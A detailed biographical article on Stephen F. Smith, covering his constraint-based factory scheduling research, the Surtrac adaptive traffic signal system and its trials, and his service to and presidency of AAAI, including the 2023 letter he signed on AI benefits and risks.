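# Stephen F. Smith: scheduling researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence

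## Education and early research on learning and factory scheduling, to the 1990s

Stephen F. Smith is president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) and a research professor at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where he directs the Intelligent Coordination and Logistics (ICL) Laboratory. He works on planning and scheduling software, including Surtrac, a system in which each intersection schedules its own traffic signals.

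Planning means choosing which actions will reach a goal. Scheduling means deciding when each action happens and which machine, vehicle or person it uses. Suppose a workshop has one milling machine and two metal parts to finish. Deciding that each part needs milling is planning. The scheduler must then fit the two milling tasks onto the one machine. Task A takes 4 hours and must fit between hour 0 and hour 10. Task B takes 5 hours and must fit between hour 2, when its metal arrives, and hour 12. These limits are constraints, which restrict what counts as an acceptable schedule. Another constraint is that the machine holds one part at a time. Constraint-based scheduling builds a schedule by narrowing the possible times and orders until the schedule meets every constraint.

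Two tasks can be done in only two sequences, so anyone can check both, but a real factory has far more possible schedules. Fox, Allen and colleagues (1983) calculated in *ISIS*, their report on a factory scheduler, that ten orders passing through five machines allow about 10<sup>32</sup>. A genetic algorithm can search so large a space by keeping a population of candidate solutions and recombining and altering the better ones. In a bigger version of the workshop, each candidate could be a sequence of jobs, scored by how many parts it finishes on time. Smith worked on genetic algorithms before he turned to factory scheduling.

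### Pittsburgh and LS-1

Smith earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics at Westminster College, then a master's and a doctorate in computer science at the University of Pittsburgh (AAAI, 2022). His 1980 doctoral dissertation was about a learning program called LS-1.

LS-1 learned rules of the form "if this condition holds, take that action". A complete list of such rules makes up a small program that can play a game or find a way through a maze, and each candidate in LS-1's population was one of these lists. The system ran each list on the task, gave the whole list a single score, and used the scores to choose which lists to recombine and alter for the next generation.

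John Holland, who worked on genetic algorithms at the University of Michigan, had designed "classifier systems" in which each member of the population was a single rule and the rules together formed the program. This made credit harder to assign, because when a game went well the system had to work out which rules were responsible. LS-1 avoided the problem by scoring only whole programs, but it had to run every program in the population to score it. Researchers later named the two designs after the universities, and evolving whole rule sets became the "Pittsburgh approach", which they associate with Smith and Kenneth De Jong.

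Smith tested LS-1 on maze tasks, which it learned, and on poker betting, where its opponent was a version of a program by Donald Waterman. In his Stanford dissertation, *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, Waterman (1968) had written rules of thumb as separate if-then rules so that the program could change them as it learned. In *Flexible Learning of Problem Solving Heuristics Through Adaptive Search*, Smith (1983) reported that his system and an earlier learning system reached comparable levels of play, although the earlier one depended on a good deal of built-in knowledge of the game. The result was interesting because the designer had to supply so little, but it was based on only one card game.

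He continued to use genetic algorithms when he moved into scheduling. In *Using Genetic Algorithms to Schedule Flow Shop Releases*, Cleveland and Smith (1989) applied them to the release of jobs into a flow shop, a factory where every job visits the machines in the same order. On his Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute page, Smith still lists among his interests genetic algorithms that learn rule-based decision models from feedback, a description that also fits LS-1.

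### ISIS: everything the plant cares about

Smith had moved to Carnegie Mellon, also in Pittsburgh, by the first half of 1983. Neither AAAI's announcement nor *Stephen Smith*, a biographical page at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gives a date or reason for the move. *Job-Shop Scheduling* (Fox, Allen and Strohm, 1982) described a version of the factory scheduler ISIS, but Smith was not a co-author. He was a co-author of a May 1983 conference paper on the system, *ISIS* (Fox, Smith and colleagues, 1983). He had therefore joined a project that Mark Fox was already leading.

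The test site was a plant that made steam turbine blades, with 100 to 200 orders in process at any time. Fox and his co-authors found that the plant's human scheduler spent only 10 to 20 percent of his time scheduling. He spent the rest talking to other employees to learn what else should affect an order. Commercial software of the time scheduled mostly by capacity and due dates. ISIS was meant to put the information the scheduler gathered from other employees into the computer.

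As a result the word "constraint" covered a great deal. Fox and colleagues sorted the plant's constraints into five kinds:

- organisational goals, such as due dates, costs and the amount of unfinished work on the floor;
- physical limits, such as the length of blade a milling machine can take;
- causal restrictions, for example that one operation must precede another or that a tool and an operator must be present;
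- the availability of machines that other orders have already reserved;
- preferences, such as a supervisor's liking for one machine over another, where nobody has the figures to turn the liking into a cost.

Such varied constraints conflict; shipping an order early, for example, may require a faster, more expensive machine. *Constraint Guided Scheduling*, Fox's 1990 history of the project, explains that there may be no schedule that satisfies every constraint, so the program has to relax some and look for the best compromise. In ISIS, a constraint could include acceptable alternatives, such as a later due date, each with a rating. A rating of 0 ruled out a choice, 1 meant indifference and 2 meant full support. ISIS scored a partial schedule by averaging the ratings, weighted by the importance of each constraint.

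ISIS scheduled one order at a time, in four steps. It picked the most urgent order, then estimated the earliest start and latest finish of each operation, given existing reservations. Next, it ran a beam search, which extends many partial schedules step by step and keeps only the few best-scoring ones at each step. Finally, it fixed the reservations, adjusting them to shorten the order's time in the plant. The second step proved important when Fox and colleagues loaded an empty model of part of the plant with 85 orders spanning two years. A version with only the beam search delivered 68 of the orders late, because it could not predict that they would pile up at the final straightening area. The four-step version delivered 14 late and cut the time to complete the whole set from 903 days to about 566.

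That is a large gain, but the two versions differed in more than the capacity estimate. The better one also initially reserved as much machine time as was available, while the other reserved the earliest slot. The experiment does not separate the two effects. Fox and colleagues also did not compare ISIS with the plant's own schedules in this test, so the 14 late orders show an improvement only over the first version.

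### OPIS: where to look first

Scheduling a factory one order at a time gives each order a good route but neglects how best to use the one machine that every order is waiting for. Smith worked on this problem with Peng Si Ow. *Constructing and Maintaining Detailed Production Plans* (Smith, Fox and Ow, 1986) presented two systems for weighing a factory's conflicting requirements when making and revising schedules. OPIS, the "opportunistic intelligent scheduler", succeeded ISIS.

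OPIS was "opportunistic" in that it had no fixed sequence of steps. It could schedule by order, following one job through its operations, or by resource, arranging all the jobs that needed one machine or group of machines. It chose which approach to use, and in what sequence, by identifying where demand was likely to exceed capacity. Smith, Ow and colleagues built the system in the "blackboard" style (*OPIS*, 1990), in which separate modules read and change one shared schedule and a controller selects which module runs next.

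When a machine broke down and the existing schedule no longer worked, OPIS had to select where to focus the repair. According to Ow, Smith and Thiriez (1988), the program first traced the consequences of the change and listed the conflicts. These could involve time, such as an operation scheduled to start before the previous operation on the same order had finished, or capacity, when operations needed more of a machine than was available. The program then grouped the conflicts by the resource involved, usually a group of similar machines, and focused the repair on that resource.

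OPIS took a short conflict as a sign that the existing sequence was still sound, and pushed the affected operations later. For a long conflict, it checked how much idle capacity the resource had around that time. If there was little, the resource was a bottleneck. OPIS then drew up a new sequence for the whole resource if many operations were in conflict or if there was room to bring other work forward; otherwise, it moved only the one or two operations in conflict. If there was plenty of idle capacity, the resource was not the real problem, so OPIS rescheduled the affected order instead. An order with time to spare had to fit around existing reservations, but an order that was going to be late could displace lower-priority work or swap places with another order of the same type. OPIS rechecked the conflicts after each repair, since moving one operation tends to disrupt others further along.

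The evidence for OPIS is less developed than its design. In *Viewing Scheduling as an Opportunistic Problem Solving Process*, Ow and Smith (1988) reported "limited testing" of an early version, with encouraging results against ISIS and a dispatching system, which uses a simple rule to pick the next job whenever a machine becomes free. To test the repair model, Ow and colleagues generated schedules, introduced breakdowns or failed operations, and tried alternative repairs on each problem. The repair the model prescribed was among the best in every experiment they reported, which they presented as support for portions of the model. In *An Integrated Framework for Generating and Revising Factory Schedules*, Smith, Ow and colleagues later claimed only that the experiments had demonstrated the method's "potential" for both making and revising schedules.

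Schedulers of this kind committed to a large block of decisions, covering either all the work on one resource or all of one job, before they looked again for the worst bottleneck. *MICRO-BOSS*, which describes a scheduler built by Norman Sadeh, another Carnegie Mellon researcher, notes that new bottlenecks can form in the meantime. *The MICRO-BOSS scheduling system* presents Sadeh's solution, which was to monitor bottlenecks while building the schedule and continually redirect the search to the most critical one.

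### Slack: a cheaper way to choose

Smith then moved away from more elaborate bottleneck analysis. He and Cheng-Chung Cheng took up a stricter problem than the one ISIS had handled, in which every job has a ready time and a deadline that the program may not relax. Smith and Cheng (1993) searched for an order between each pair of operations that need the same machine and left exact start times open, whereas most researchers had searched for a start time for each operation.

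The method turns on slack, the spare time left if two tasks that need the same resource go in a given order. The formula is:

slack (first, then second) = second's deadline − first's earliest start − both durations

In the workshop example from the beginning of this section, the two tasks together take 9 hours. If A goes before B, the slack is 12 − 0 − 9 = 3 hours. If B goes before A, the slack is 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 hour. A negative figure means that the order cannot work. Here, B would run from hour 2 to hour 7 and A from hour 7 to hour 11, an hour past A's deadline, so A must go first.

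The program records that decision and tightens the limits. B can no longer start before hour 4, the earliest A could finish. A must now end by hour 7, to leave B its 5 hours before hour 12. These new limits may settle the order of other pairs, because an operation that has to finish earlier on one machine can force a choice on the machine before it. If both orders of some pair have negative slack, no schedule can follow from the decisions made so far. Smith and Cheng credited this test to Erschler, Roubellat and Vernhes, who had published it in an operations research journal in 1976.

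Their own contribution covers the case the older test leaves open, when both orders are still possible. If A's deadline were hour 13, putting B before A would leave 2 hours of slack, and putting A before B would still leave 3. The program first chooses the undecided pair with the smallest slack in the whole problem, on the reasoning that a tight decision only gets tighter if delayed. It then picks the order that leaves that pair more slack, so A would again go first.

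Smith and Cheng tested the simple rule on 60 randomly generated problems from Sadeh's dissertation, each with ten jobs, five machines and at least one solution. It solved 56. All four failures were in the hardest group, which had tight deadlines and two bottleneck machines. Three standard dispatching rules each solved between 42 and 47. Two programs that analysed competition for machines across the whole problem, one by Sadeh with improved backtracking and one by Nicola Muscettola, solved all 60.

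A plausible cause of the remaining failures was that the rule looked only at the smaller slack of each pair. It treated a pair with slacks of 3 and 20 hours as more urgent than a pair with 5 and 5, although one option for the first pair left 20 hours of slack. Smith and Cheng therefore divided each slack by a root of the ratio between the smaller and the larger. With a square root, the smaller figure for the 3-and-20 pair rises to about 7.7 while the 5-and-5 pair stays at 5, so the program settles the 5-and-5 pair first. Versions with a single root solved 58 problems, and one that added two figures calculated with different roots solved all 60.

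It did so in 0.3 seconds on average, against 78 seconds for Muscettola's program and 128 for Sadeh's. All three ran on the same model of workstation, but Smith and Cheng's was written in C and the other two in Lisp. The choice of language explains some of the several-hundredfold difference, but probably not much of it. The perfect score calls for more caution, because Smith and Cheng tried several formulas on the same 60 problems and had no fresh set to confirm the best one. They also acknowledged that the pruning test becomes less effective when due dates are treated as preferences, as they were in ISIS.

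### Did he pioneer the field?

AAAI wrote in 2022 that Smith "pioneered the development and use of constraint-based search and optimization models" for planning and scheduling. ITIF uses the same words on a page that lists him as a current AAAI councilor, a post he held from 2014 to 2017. The phrase is therefore older than AAAI's announcement, and it probably comes from a biography that Smith supplied, not from independent assessments by the two organizations.

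Smith was not the first to work on constraint-directed scheduling. ISIS existed before his name appeared on it, and Fox was the lead author of the early papers. A chronology from Fox's laboratory at the University of Toronto calls ISIS the first constraint-directed scheduling system and traces the distinctive reasoning in OPIS to research by Smith and Ow. The laboratory is not a neutral source, but the publication record agrees with it on both points. ISIS also had forerunners. Erschler's group had been using time limits to rule out sequences since 1976, and Fox, Smith and their co-authors cited Mark Stefik's 1981 work on planning with constraints. When they wrote in 1983 that ISIS did something "for the first time", they meant a general method for representing and using the wide variety of constraints found in a job shop.

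By the early 1990s the field was crowded. Smith and Cheng listed half a dozen recent programs that treated scheduling as a constraint problem, including Mark Johnston's SPIKE, which scheduled observations for the Hubble Space Telescope. "Pioneered" is fair if it means that Smith was one of a small group who built such systems in the early 1980s and kept improving them. The claim is stronger for scheduling than for planning, which these early papers hardly discuss. The ideas that can best be credited to him are the switching between orders and bottlenecks in OPIS, which he shares with Ow, and the use of slack to choose what to decide next, which he shares with Cheng.

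## The Carnegie Mellon laboratory and the Surtrac traffic signals, 1990s to 2026

Smith's factory schedulers started from a known list of orders and revised the schedule when a machine broke down. In the projects he has since led at the ICL Laboratory, new jobs keep arriving while the schedule is running.

Staff at Carnegie Mellon University's Intelligent Coordination and Logistics Laboratory develop planning, scheduling and control software for large organisations, with applications in manufacturing, transport logistics and space missions. The laboratory's page gives no founding date, but the laboratory probably dates from the 1990s, since the page presents electronic marketplaces as new and one of Smith's military projects had a release planned for 1999. Funding has varied by project. The airlift scheduler was part of a US Air Force software programme, while Pittsburgh foundations supported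 the first traffic signals.

### Airlift and shared schedules

Smith's group built the Barrel Allocator, a program for the "barrel masters" who assign aircraft and crews to transport missions at the Air Force's Air Mobility Command. Requests come in one by one, and changing an assignment is disruptive once a crew has its orders. *Continuous Management of Airlift and Tanker Resources* (Smith, Becker and Kramer, 2004) describes how the program fits in an urgent mission while disturbing as few others as possible. It can also merge missions to reduce unproductive flying. When it cannot meet every requirement, it offers the planner several ways of relaxing some of them, much as ISIS relaxed due dates in the turbine plant.

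Carnegie Mellon University's *AMC Barrelmaster Scheduling* reports that the group's tests on the command's historical data found potential for a "substantial reduction" in unproductive flying time, but it gives no figure. The group expected the program to be in operational use in August 1999, but it entered the command's planning system in September 2000, and only as an experimental module. *Airlift Mission Monitoring and Dynamic Rescheduling* (Wilkins, Smith and colleagues, 2008) describes a later prototype that dealt with missions already under way. It was designed for flight managers, who each looked after individual missions and often solved a problem on one flight in a way that harmed another.

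Smith also worked on schedules that leave room for delay. In the workshop example, if task A goes first, A can start at any time from hour 0 to hour 3, and B at any time from hour 4 to hour 7, as long as B waits for A to finish. A schedule that records these ranges instead of exact times still holds if A starts two hours late. The problem is harder when several agents, or programs that make their own decisions, each have part of the schedule and none has all of it. In 2007, Smith and four co-authors published a method for managing flexible schedules in this setting. Its main influence on his own later work was on the traffic system. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) cites the method among the multi-agent research whose perspective it follows, and treats each intersection as an agent.

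### How Surtrac times a signal

In 2009 the industrialist Henry Hillman's foundation gave Carnegie Mellon money to work on Pittsburgh's congestion, and the gift led to Traffic21, a transport research institute at the university. According to a spring 2022 feature in Popular Science, *The future of open city streets could start with smarter traffic lights*, Smith got the idea for Surtrac at a red light in the East Liberty neighbourhood. He noticed the traffic camera and realised that the city already had the sensors he needed.

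Most American traffic signals follow a timer, but Surtrac uses a computer in the roadside cabinet to work out a new schedule from the approaching traffic. Cameras or other detectors cover the stop line, a point well upstream and the exits from the intersection. The exit detectors also provide early data on traffic heading to the next intersection.

The software groups approaching vehicles into clusters. A cluster is either a queue that the software expects to form at the light or a platoon, which is a group of vehicles travelling together. Each cluster is a job, and the intersection is the one machine that every job needs, like the milling machine in the workshop. Clusters on the same approach must keep their order, and the schedule may not interrupt a cluster partway through. Unlike the workshop's tasks, clusters have no deadlines. The software looks for the sequence that minimizes the vehicles'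 total delay.

Suppose that two cars are waiting on a side street and need 5 seconds of green. Ten cars on the main road will arrive in 3 seconds and need 20 seconds. Ignoring the time lost when the lights change, there are two choices:

- If the side street goes first, ten cars wait 2 seconds each, a total of 20 seconds.
- If the main road goes first, two cars wait 23 seconds each, a total of 46 seconds.

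The side street should go first. But if the ten cars were already at the light, the totals would be 50 and 40 seconds, and the main road should go first. A three-second difference in arrival time changes which road should go first, so the average flow over several minutes is a poor guide.

With ten clusters on each of two approaches, there are 184,756 possible sequences. The program builds them up one cluster at a time. Whenever two partial sequences have served the same clusters and ended with the same signal phase (a set of movements that get a green light together), it keeps the one with less delay so far and drops the other. Smith and his co-authors give an upper limit on the number of steps:

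steps ≤ (number of phases)² × (clusters on approach 1 + 1) × (clusters on approach 2 + 1) × …

For two phases and ten clusters on each approach, that is 4 × 11 × 11 = 484 steps. The shortcut can miss the best schedule, because the partial sequence with less delay so far may finish later and hold up everything behind it. The team therefore calls its schedules "near optimal". In earlier tests, the method ran 100 to 10,000 times as fast as other leading methods and also reduced delay.

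In the first trial, each schedule used predicted arrivals up to 120 seconds ahead, but only its first part took effect. The computer sends the signal controller a command to extend the current green or move to the next phase, then makes a new schedule, as often as once a second. The controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and the safety rules.

Each intersection also uses its schedule and recent turning patterns to estimate which vehicles it will release and when. It sends this forecast to its downstream neighbours, which combine it with their own detector readings to plan for vehicles that are not yet in view. Their forecasts then pass some of this information further along the road.

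### Why the design scales, and where it can fail

Each intersection needs to exchange messages only with its direct neighbours, and no computer holds a plan for the whole network. A city can therefore add another intersection without increasing the load on any central machine. If one computer fails, the others keep running.

However, a forecast goes out of date when the neighbouring intersection that sent it changes its schedule. Gaps between clusters usually absorb a small change, but they may not on short blocks. Small inconsistencies can also make neighbouring schedules swing back and forth, which Smith and colleagues call "nervousness". Another problem is spillback, where a queue grows back from one light until it blocks the intersection behind. The team added a mechanism for each problem. The one for spillback changes phases early, before the road fills.

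An intersection that loses its connection to a neighbour can rely on recent data for about 20 seconds. After that it would detect no new vehicles coming from that neighbour and could give the road too little green time, so the software substitutes a forecast based on the flow at the stop line. None of these measures guarantees a good result for the whole network, because each intersection still minimises delay at its own lights, even when that is bad for the next intersection.

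Smith and his co-authors acknowledge that Surtrac's basic method of coordination is essentially the one in PRODYN, a system from the 1980s. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) is therefore too generous in calling Surtrac "the world's first decentralized smart adaptive traffic signal system". Smith and his co-authors have a stronger claim to originality for reducing traffic to clusters, which made it possible to compute a long schedule every second.

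### The East Liberty trial

Surtrac began running at nine intersections in East Liberty in June 2012. Three major roads cross there, and the intersections were on average only 382 feet apart. To compare the new signals with the old ones, the team drove the 12 busiest routes through the area while a phone app recorded their position. They did this under the old signals in March 2012 and under Surtrac in June. Each time, they drove all 12 routes three times in each of four weekday periods, plus an extra Friday run in the evening rush. The table shows the reductions they reported.

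| Period | Travel time | Waiting time | Stops | Emissions (modelled) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30.1% | 47.8% | 29.1% | 23.8% |
| Midday | 32.8% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 29.0% |
| Afternoon rush | 22.7% | 35.6% | 8.9% | 18.4% |
| Evening | 17.5% | 27.6% | 35.0% | 14.0% |
| Overall | 25.8% | 40.6% | 31.3% | 21.5% |

The travel times, waiting times and stops come from the recorded drives. The team calculated emissions with a fuel-consumption model rather than measuring them. It projected a saving of 588 tonnes a year, which is the estimated daily saving multiplied by about 261, roughly the number of weekdays in a year.

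These are large gains, but the sample was small and the people who built the system also tested it. Traffic was about 5 percent heavier in June, which if anything should have made Surtrac's results worse. The choice of baseline is a bigger concern. The old rush-hour plans dated from early 2011, and redevelopment was changing the neighbourhood's traffic. Outside the rush hours, eight of the intersections responded to waiting vehicles but did not coordinate with one another, and the ninth ran a single fixed plan all day. Travel time fell most at midday, when Surtrac replaced uncoordinated signals. Updated conventional timings might have produced part of the benefit.

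In each period except midday, four of the 12 routes got worse on at least some measures. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *A decentralized signal system pilot showed overall improvements* (2013), these were generally the routes that the old rush-hour plans had favoured, and no route did worse in all four periods. The department was summarising the team's report, not evaluating the pilot separately.

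In July 2015, Fortune (2015) reported that Pittsburgh would retime the conventional lights before Surtrac took over another 25 signals. Retiming them first would allow a fairer test, but the 2012 percentages remained the standard evidence for the system. Popular Science repeated them in 2022, and so did EP&T Magazine's *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow* (2022), which presented them as general results without mentioning the nine intersections.

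Traffic Technology Today reported that travel time fell by 16 percent and delay by 20 percent at three intersections using Surtrac in Portland, Maine. The reduction amounted to 17 seconds per traveller, but the magazine did not identify who made the measurements. Aleksander Stevanovic, a traffic engineer at Florida Atlantic University, told Smart Cities Dive that Surtrac was "in theory" one of the best systems. He wanted tests at six or more further sites with different conditions, such as longer blocks and faster traffic. The Portland result supports the idea that Surtrac can work outside Pittsburgh, but it is far more limited than the tests he wanted.

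### Pedestrians, buses and connected cars

The East Liberty trial did not measure how long pedestrians waited. Smith told Smart Cities Dive that pedestrians immediately complained of "feeling left out of the picture". The cameras pointed at vehicles, so the delay that the software tried to reduce included little or none of the time people spent waiting at the kerb. The team responded by setting a maximum wait for pedestrians. Nick Ross, Pittsburgh's chief traffic engineer and a cycling advocate, told Popular Science that the initial system had been "very good at moving cars" but shared known flaws of adaptive signals, many of which favour one kind of traveller over others.

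The city later asked for an upgrade that would coordinate the walk signals better with the traffic lights. Carnegie Mellon University's *Surtrac 2.0* forecast that the share of time available for walking would rise by 20 to 70 percent, depending on the intersection. The forecast came from a preliminary analysis of selected sites, and a longer walk signal does not necessarily mean that people wait less. In 2018 the laboratory built PedPal, a prototype phone app that lets pedestrians with disabilities request more time to cross.

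The scheduling method does not have to favour cars. Smith thinks pedestrians and cyclists can be jobs just as vehicles can, and that the difficulty is detecting them. *Smart Infrastructure for Future Urban Mobility*, Octo Telematics' summary of an article based on Smith's 2018 Engelmore award lecture, adds that the software can weight different kinds of traffic differently. A city could therefore make a bus count for more than a car, though choosing the weights is a political decision.

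Smoother traffic could also lead more people to drive. When Mobility Lab raised this with Karen Lightman, the director of Carnegie Mellon's smart-cities initiative Metro21, she replied that policymakers decide whether cars, buses or bicycles get priority, which does not address whether driving increases. The 2012 trial could not show this either, because the team made its second set of drives in the same month that the system began continuous operation, too soon for travel habits to change much.

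Connected vehicles, which exchange data with the signals, can improve the forecasts. Surtrac normally estimates from recent traffic how many vehicles will turn at an intersection, but it does not need to guess for a vehicle that shares its route. In a simulation, Smith found that vehicles sharing their routes moved through the network 20 percent faster without affecting the others. Popular Science later reported a figure of up to 35 percent from initial tests of Routecast, an update that also uses data from buses, electric bicycles and phones. The magazine did not specify whether those tests took place on real streets.

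### Rapid Flow and the spread of the system

Smith and Greg Barlow, who had worked on Surtrac as a postdoctoral researcher, founded Rapid Flow Technologies to sell it. The company, headed by Smith, spun out of Carnegie Mellon in 2015. Atlanta installed Surtrac on its North Avenue corridor, a project ITS International (2017) reported in September 2017. By October 2018 the company also had systems in Portland and in Needham and Quincy, Massachusetts.

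Popular Science reported in 2022 that Surtrac was in 22 cities and cost about $20,000 per intersection, compared with $115,810 for a competitor, NoTraffic. The prices cover different things, since NoTraffic installs its own cameras and Surtrac can use those a city already has.

In Pittsburgh, the network grew from nine intersections in 2012 to 24 by mid-2015 and 50 by 2018. The budget for adding about 150 more was nearly $30 million, including a $10.8 million grant from the US Department of Transportation and money from the state and city. Smith told The Pitt News that nearly 200 intersections, a third of the city's total, would have smart signals by 2019 or 2020.

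That did not happen on time. In October 2019, Carnegie Mellon University reported that the work would begin in late 2020 and that Rapid Flow would have to compete for it. In May 2022, Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022) described a plan to use the company's technology on eight corridors. Five months later, Thompson-Graves's project presentation, *City of Pittsburgh* (2022), still listed the adaptive signal system among "upcoming procurements". Smith's undated faculty page gives a figure of 50 Pittsburgh intersections, which matches reports from 2018 to spring 2022 but is not a reliable count for 2026.

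Miovision, a Canadian traffic-technology company, announced on October 11, 2022 that it had bought Rapid Flow, according to *Miovision acquires Rapid Flow Technologies*, a notice from Miovision's lawyers, Gowling WLG. Surtrac was running at 350 intersections at the time. Barlow and the rest of the team were to join Miovision and keep working in Pittsburgh. EP&T Magazine's report of the sale did not mention Smith.

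Smith has kept his post at Carnegie Mellon University, where the Robotics Institute still listed him for the ICL Laboratory in July 2026. His faculty page also describes work with Pittsburgh and Allegheny County on routing snowplows and scheduling trips for paratransit, the door-to-door service for people who cannot use ordinary buses.

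## Service to AAAI and election as its president, to early 2025

While Surtrac spread from Pittsburgh to other cities, Smith took on more of the work of running AAAI. The society began in 1979 as the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Under its bylaws, its purpose is to promote AI research and the responsible use of AI. Carnegie Mellon University's *Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence Names Professor Steve Smith* adds that the society aims to improve public understanding of AI, improve the training of people who work in the field, and advise those who plan and fund research.

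AAAI does this mostly through meetings and publications. It holds a large annual conference, smaller symposia and specialised conferences on subjects such as AI ethics, and it publishes nearly a hundred proceedings, reports, edited collections and magazine issues a year. It may not campaign for political candidates, and its bylaws forbid it to devote a substantial part of its work to influencing legislation.

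Regular members elect the President-Elect and twelve councilors, four of them each year for three-year terms. Student members cannot vote. The councilors, the officers and the chairs of six committees make up the Executive Council, which governs the society. Committee chairs can vote on the council only if they are also officers or elected councilors.

### The Fellowship

AAAI names a small percentage of its members as Fellows for life. According to AAAI, a Fellow has usually contributed to the field for at least a decade, and can earn the title through technical work or long service to the society. Members can nominate others but not themselves, and nine existing Fellows, chaired by the Past President, choose among the nominees. Under the current rules, set out in a letter inviting nominations (AAAI, 2026), references from people who have not worked closely with the candidate carry the most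 weight.

Smith became an AAAI Fellow in 2007, one of seven that year. AAAI honoured him for his work on constraint-based search, on heuristic and "mixed-initiative" approaches to scheduling, and on building AI systems that scale. Heuristics are rules of thumb, such as his slack rule. In mixed-initiative scheduling, a person and a program share the decisions, as with the Barrel Allocator.

The citation is a better guide to Smith's standing than the biographies that call him a pioneer, because other researchers had to approve the honour. It credits him with "significant contributions", the standard phrase in AAAI's list of Fellows, whereas the 2007 citation for Milind Tambe, who works on teams of software agents, uses the word "pioneering". Smith's citation praises only his technical work. Those of Yolanda Gil and Francesca Rossi, who both led AAAI before him and became Fellows in 2012, also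 praise their leadership.

### From ICAPS to the Publications Committee

Smith's first major organising role was in his own specialty. The field's main conference is the International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling (ICAPS), and he was one of the original members of its executive council. He was the conference's program chair in 2006, when his main job was to select the papers, and its general chair in 2017, when he was responsible for the whole event. ITIF's biography also lists him as associate editor of the *Journal of Scheduling* and a member of three other editorial boards.

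He was an elected councilor on AAAI's Executive Council from 2014 to 2017. Mark Fox, who had led the ISIS project, held the same post until 1993, according to AAAI's list of past officers. Rossi was a councilor until 2016, so she and Smith served together for about two years.

In 2018 Smith received the Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award, named after a former editor of *AI Magazine*, AAAI's quarterly. The magazine sponsors the award with AAAI's conference on innovative applications of AI. According to the citation, which Octo Telematics reproduced, Smith received it for his research on planning and scheduling, for applying it to practical problems, and for his service to the AI community, including outreach to related technical fields. He gave the lecture in New Orleans on February 4, 2018.

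Gil, who was president from 2018 to 2020, asked him to chair the Publications Committee. AAAI has not said when he started, but it was probably during her presidency, since the president can appoint committee chairs with the Executive Council's approval. The post came with a non-voting seat on the Council.

His main task there was to oversee a change of publishers for AAAI Press. AAAI and the MIT Press had run this imprint together for many years, publishing technical reports from AAAI's workshops and symposia and selected proceedings from other AI conferences. In 2022 AAAI credited Smith with overseeing the Press's transition "to a new set of publishers", but did not name them or explain what the work had required. Georgia Tech reported that *AI Magazine*'s spring 2024 issue appeared in the online library of Wiley, a commercial publisher, which may have been a result of this change. However,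 AAAI treats the magazine and the Press as separate divisions, so Wiley did not necessarily also take over the Press's titles.

### The 2022 election

AAAI announced on July 28, 2022, that Smith had won election as its next President-Elect. He called the post "a great honor" and said he was excited to "help AAAI steer the AI research enterprise forward".

Rossi, an IBM researcher who had become president that month, welcomed Smith's election because of his experience with AI publications and his long service to the society. She expected both to help AAAI become "more impactful". Gil, who had worked with Smith on planning research for many years before they served together on the Council, praised his "incredible creativity and energy".

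Rossi and Gil gave specific reasons for their praise, based on his record as a colleague and organiser, though colleagues quoted in a press release can be expected to be kind. Neither mentioned any position of his on how AI should develop or what risks it carries. It is also unclear how contested the election was. The bylaws allow the Nominating Committee to put forward a single candidate for President-Elect, and AAAI's announcement included no vote count or other candidate's name.

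The vote committed Smith to six years in office: two as President-Elect, two as President and two as Past President. The bylaws make each move automatic, without another election. As President-Elect he had few fixed duties. He did what the President assigned and would have stood in if the President or Past President had been unable to act. The Past President leads the committees that nominate candidates and choose Fellows. AAAI has used two-year terms since 1985 and says the three stages provide continuity when the presidency changes hands.

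### "Working Together on Our Future with AI"

As President-Elect, Smith signed *Working Together on Our Future with AI*, a 2023 letter on the benefits and risks of AI, which AAAI published. The other 18 signatories were the society's current president and all its living former presidents; eight of the 26 people who had held the office had died. Because every living president signed, Smith's signature is weaker evidence of his own views than a refusal would have been.

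The signatories wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They pointed out that AI already helps with navigation, cancer screening and sorting the post, often without people noticing. They also cited newer achievements, such as revealing the structures of hundreds of thousands of proteins, and expected AI to become increasingly important in healthcare, climate, education and engineering.

Their concerns were that AI systems could make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, give bad actors new tools and affect jobs. They did not mention human extinction or a loss of control over AI. They thought researchers could reduce the problems they listed, in some cases by using AI itself to oversee other systems, and they saw a role for standards, laws and regulations. Their recommendations were:

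- Governments should give scientists enough resources to study large-scale models, support research on AI's effects on society, encourage good risk assessment, regulate applications and combat criminal uses.
- Technology companies should find ways to give university researchers access to their models, resources and expertise. They should also be open about the technology they develop and share information about their work on safety and fairness.
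- Civil society organisations should have a say in how AI affects society.
- AAAI and its members should do more on safety, ethics and AI's short-term and long-term effects, and build these subjects into their main conferences.

The requests are modest, with no deadlines and no penalties for companies that ignore them. Some would also benefit the signatories. Fourteen of the 19 listed a university affiliation, and university researchers stood to gain from more research money and access to corporate models. The requests can still be sound, since outside researchers can hardly check a model without access to it.

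*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute dated March 22, made a much more drastic proposal. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which outside experts would then audit. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, had collected 27,565 signatures by May 5.

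The two letters differ most on whether anyone should build a more powerful system in the meantime. The pause letter's signatories wanted developers to wait until they were confident that a system's effects would be positive and its risks manageable. They also asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". The AAAI leaders set no condition for training new models, but asked governments to regulate how people use AI.

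Bart Selman, AAAI's president from 2020 to 2022, signed both the pause letter and the AAAI letter. The two groups agreed on the need for regulation, safety research and public funding, and the AAAI leaders neither endorsed nor rejected a pause.

Smith signed the AAAI letter jointly with others, so it shows what he was willing to endorse but is not evidence of his own wording or priorities. The signatories stated that the views were their own and not necessarily those of their institutions, so the letter is not official AAAI policy.

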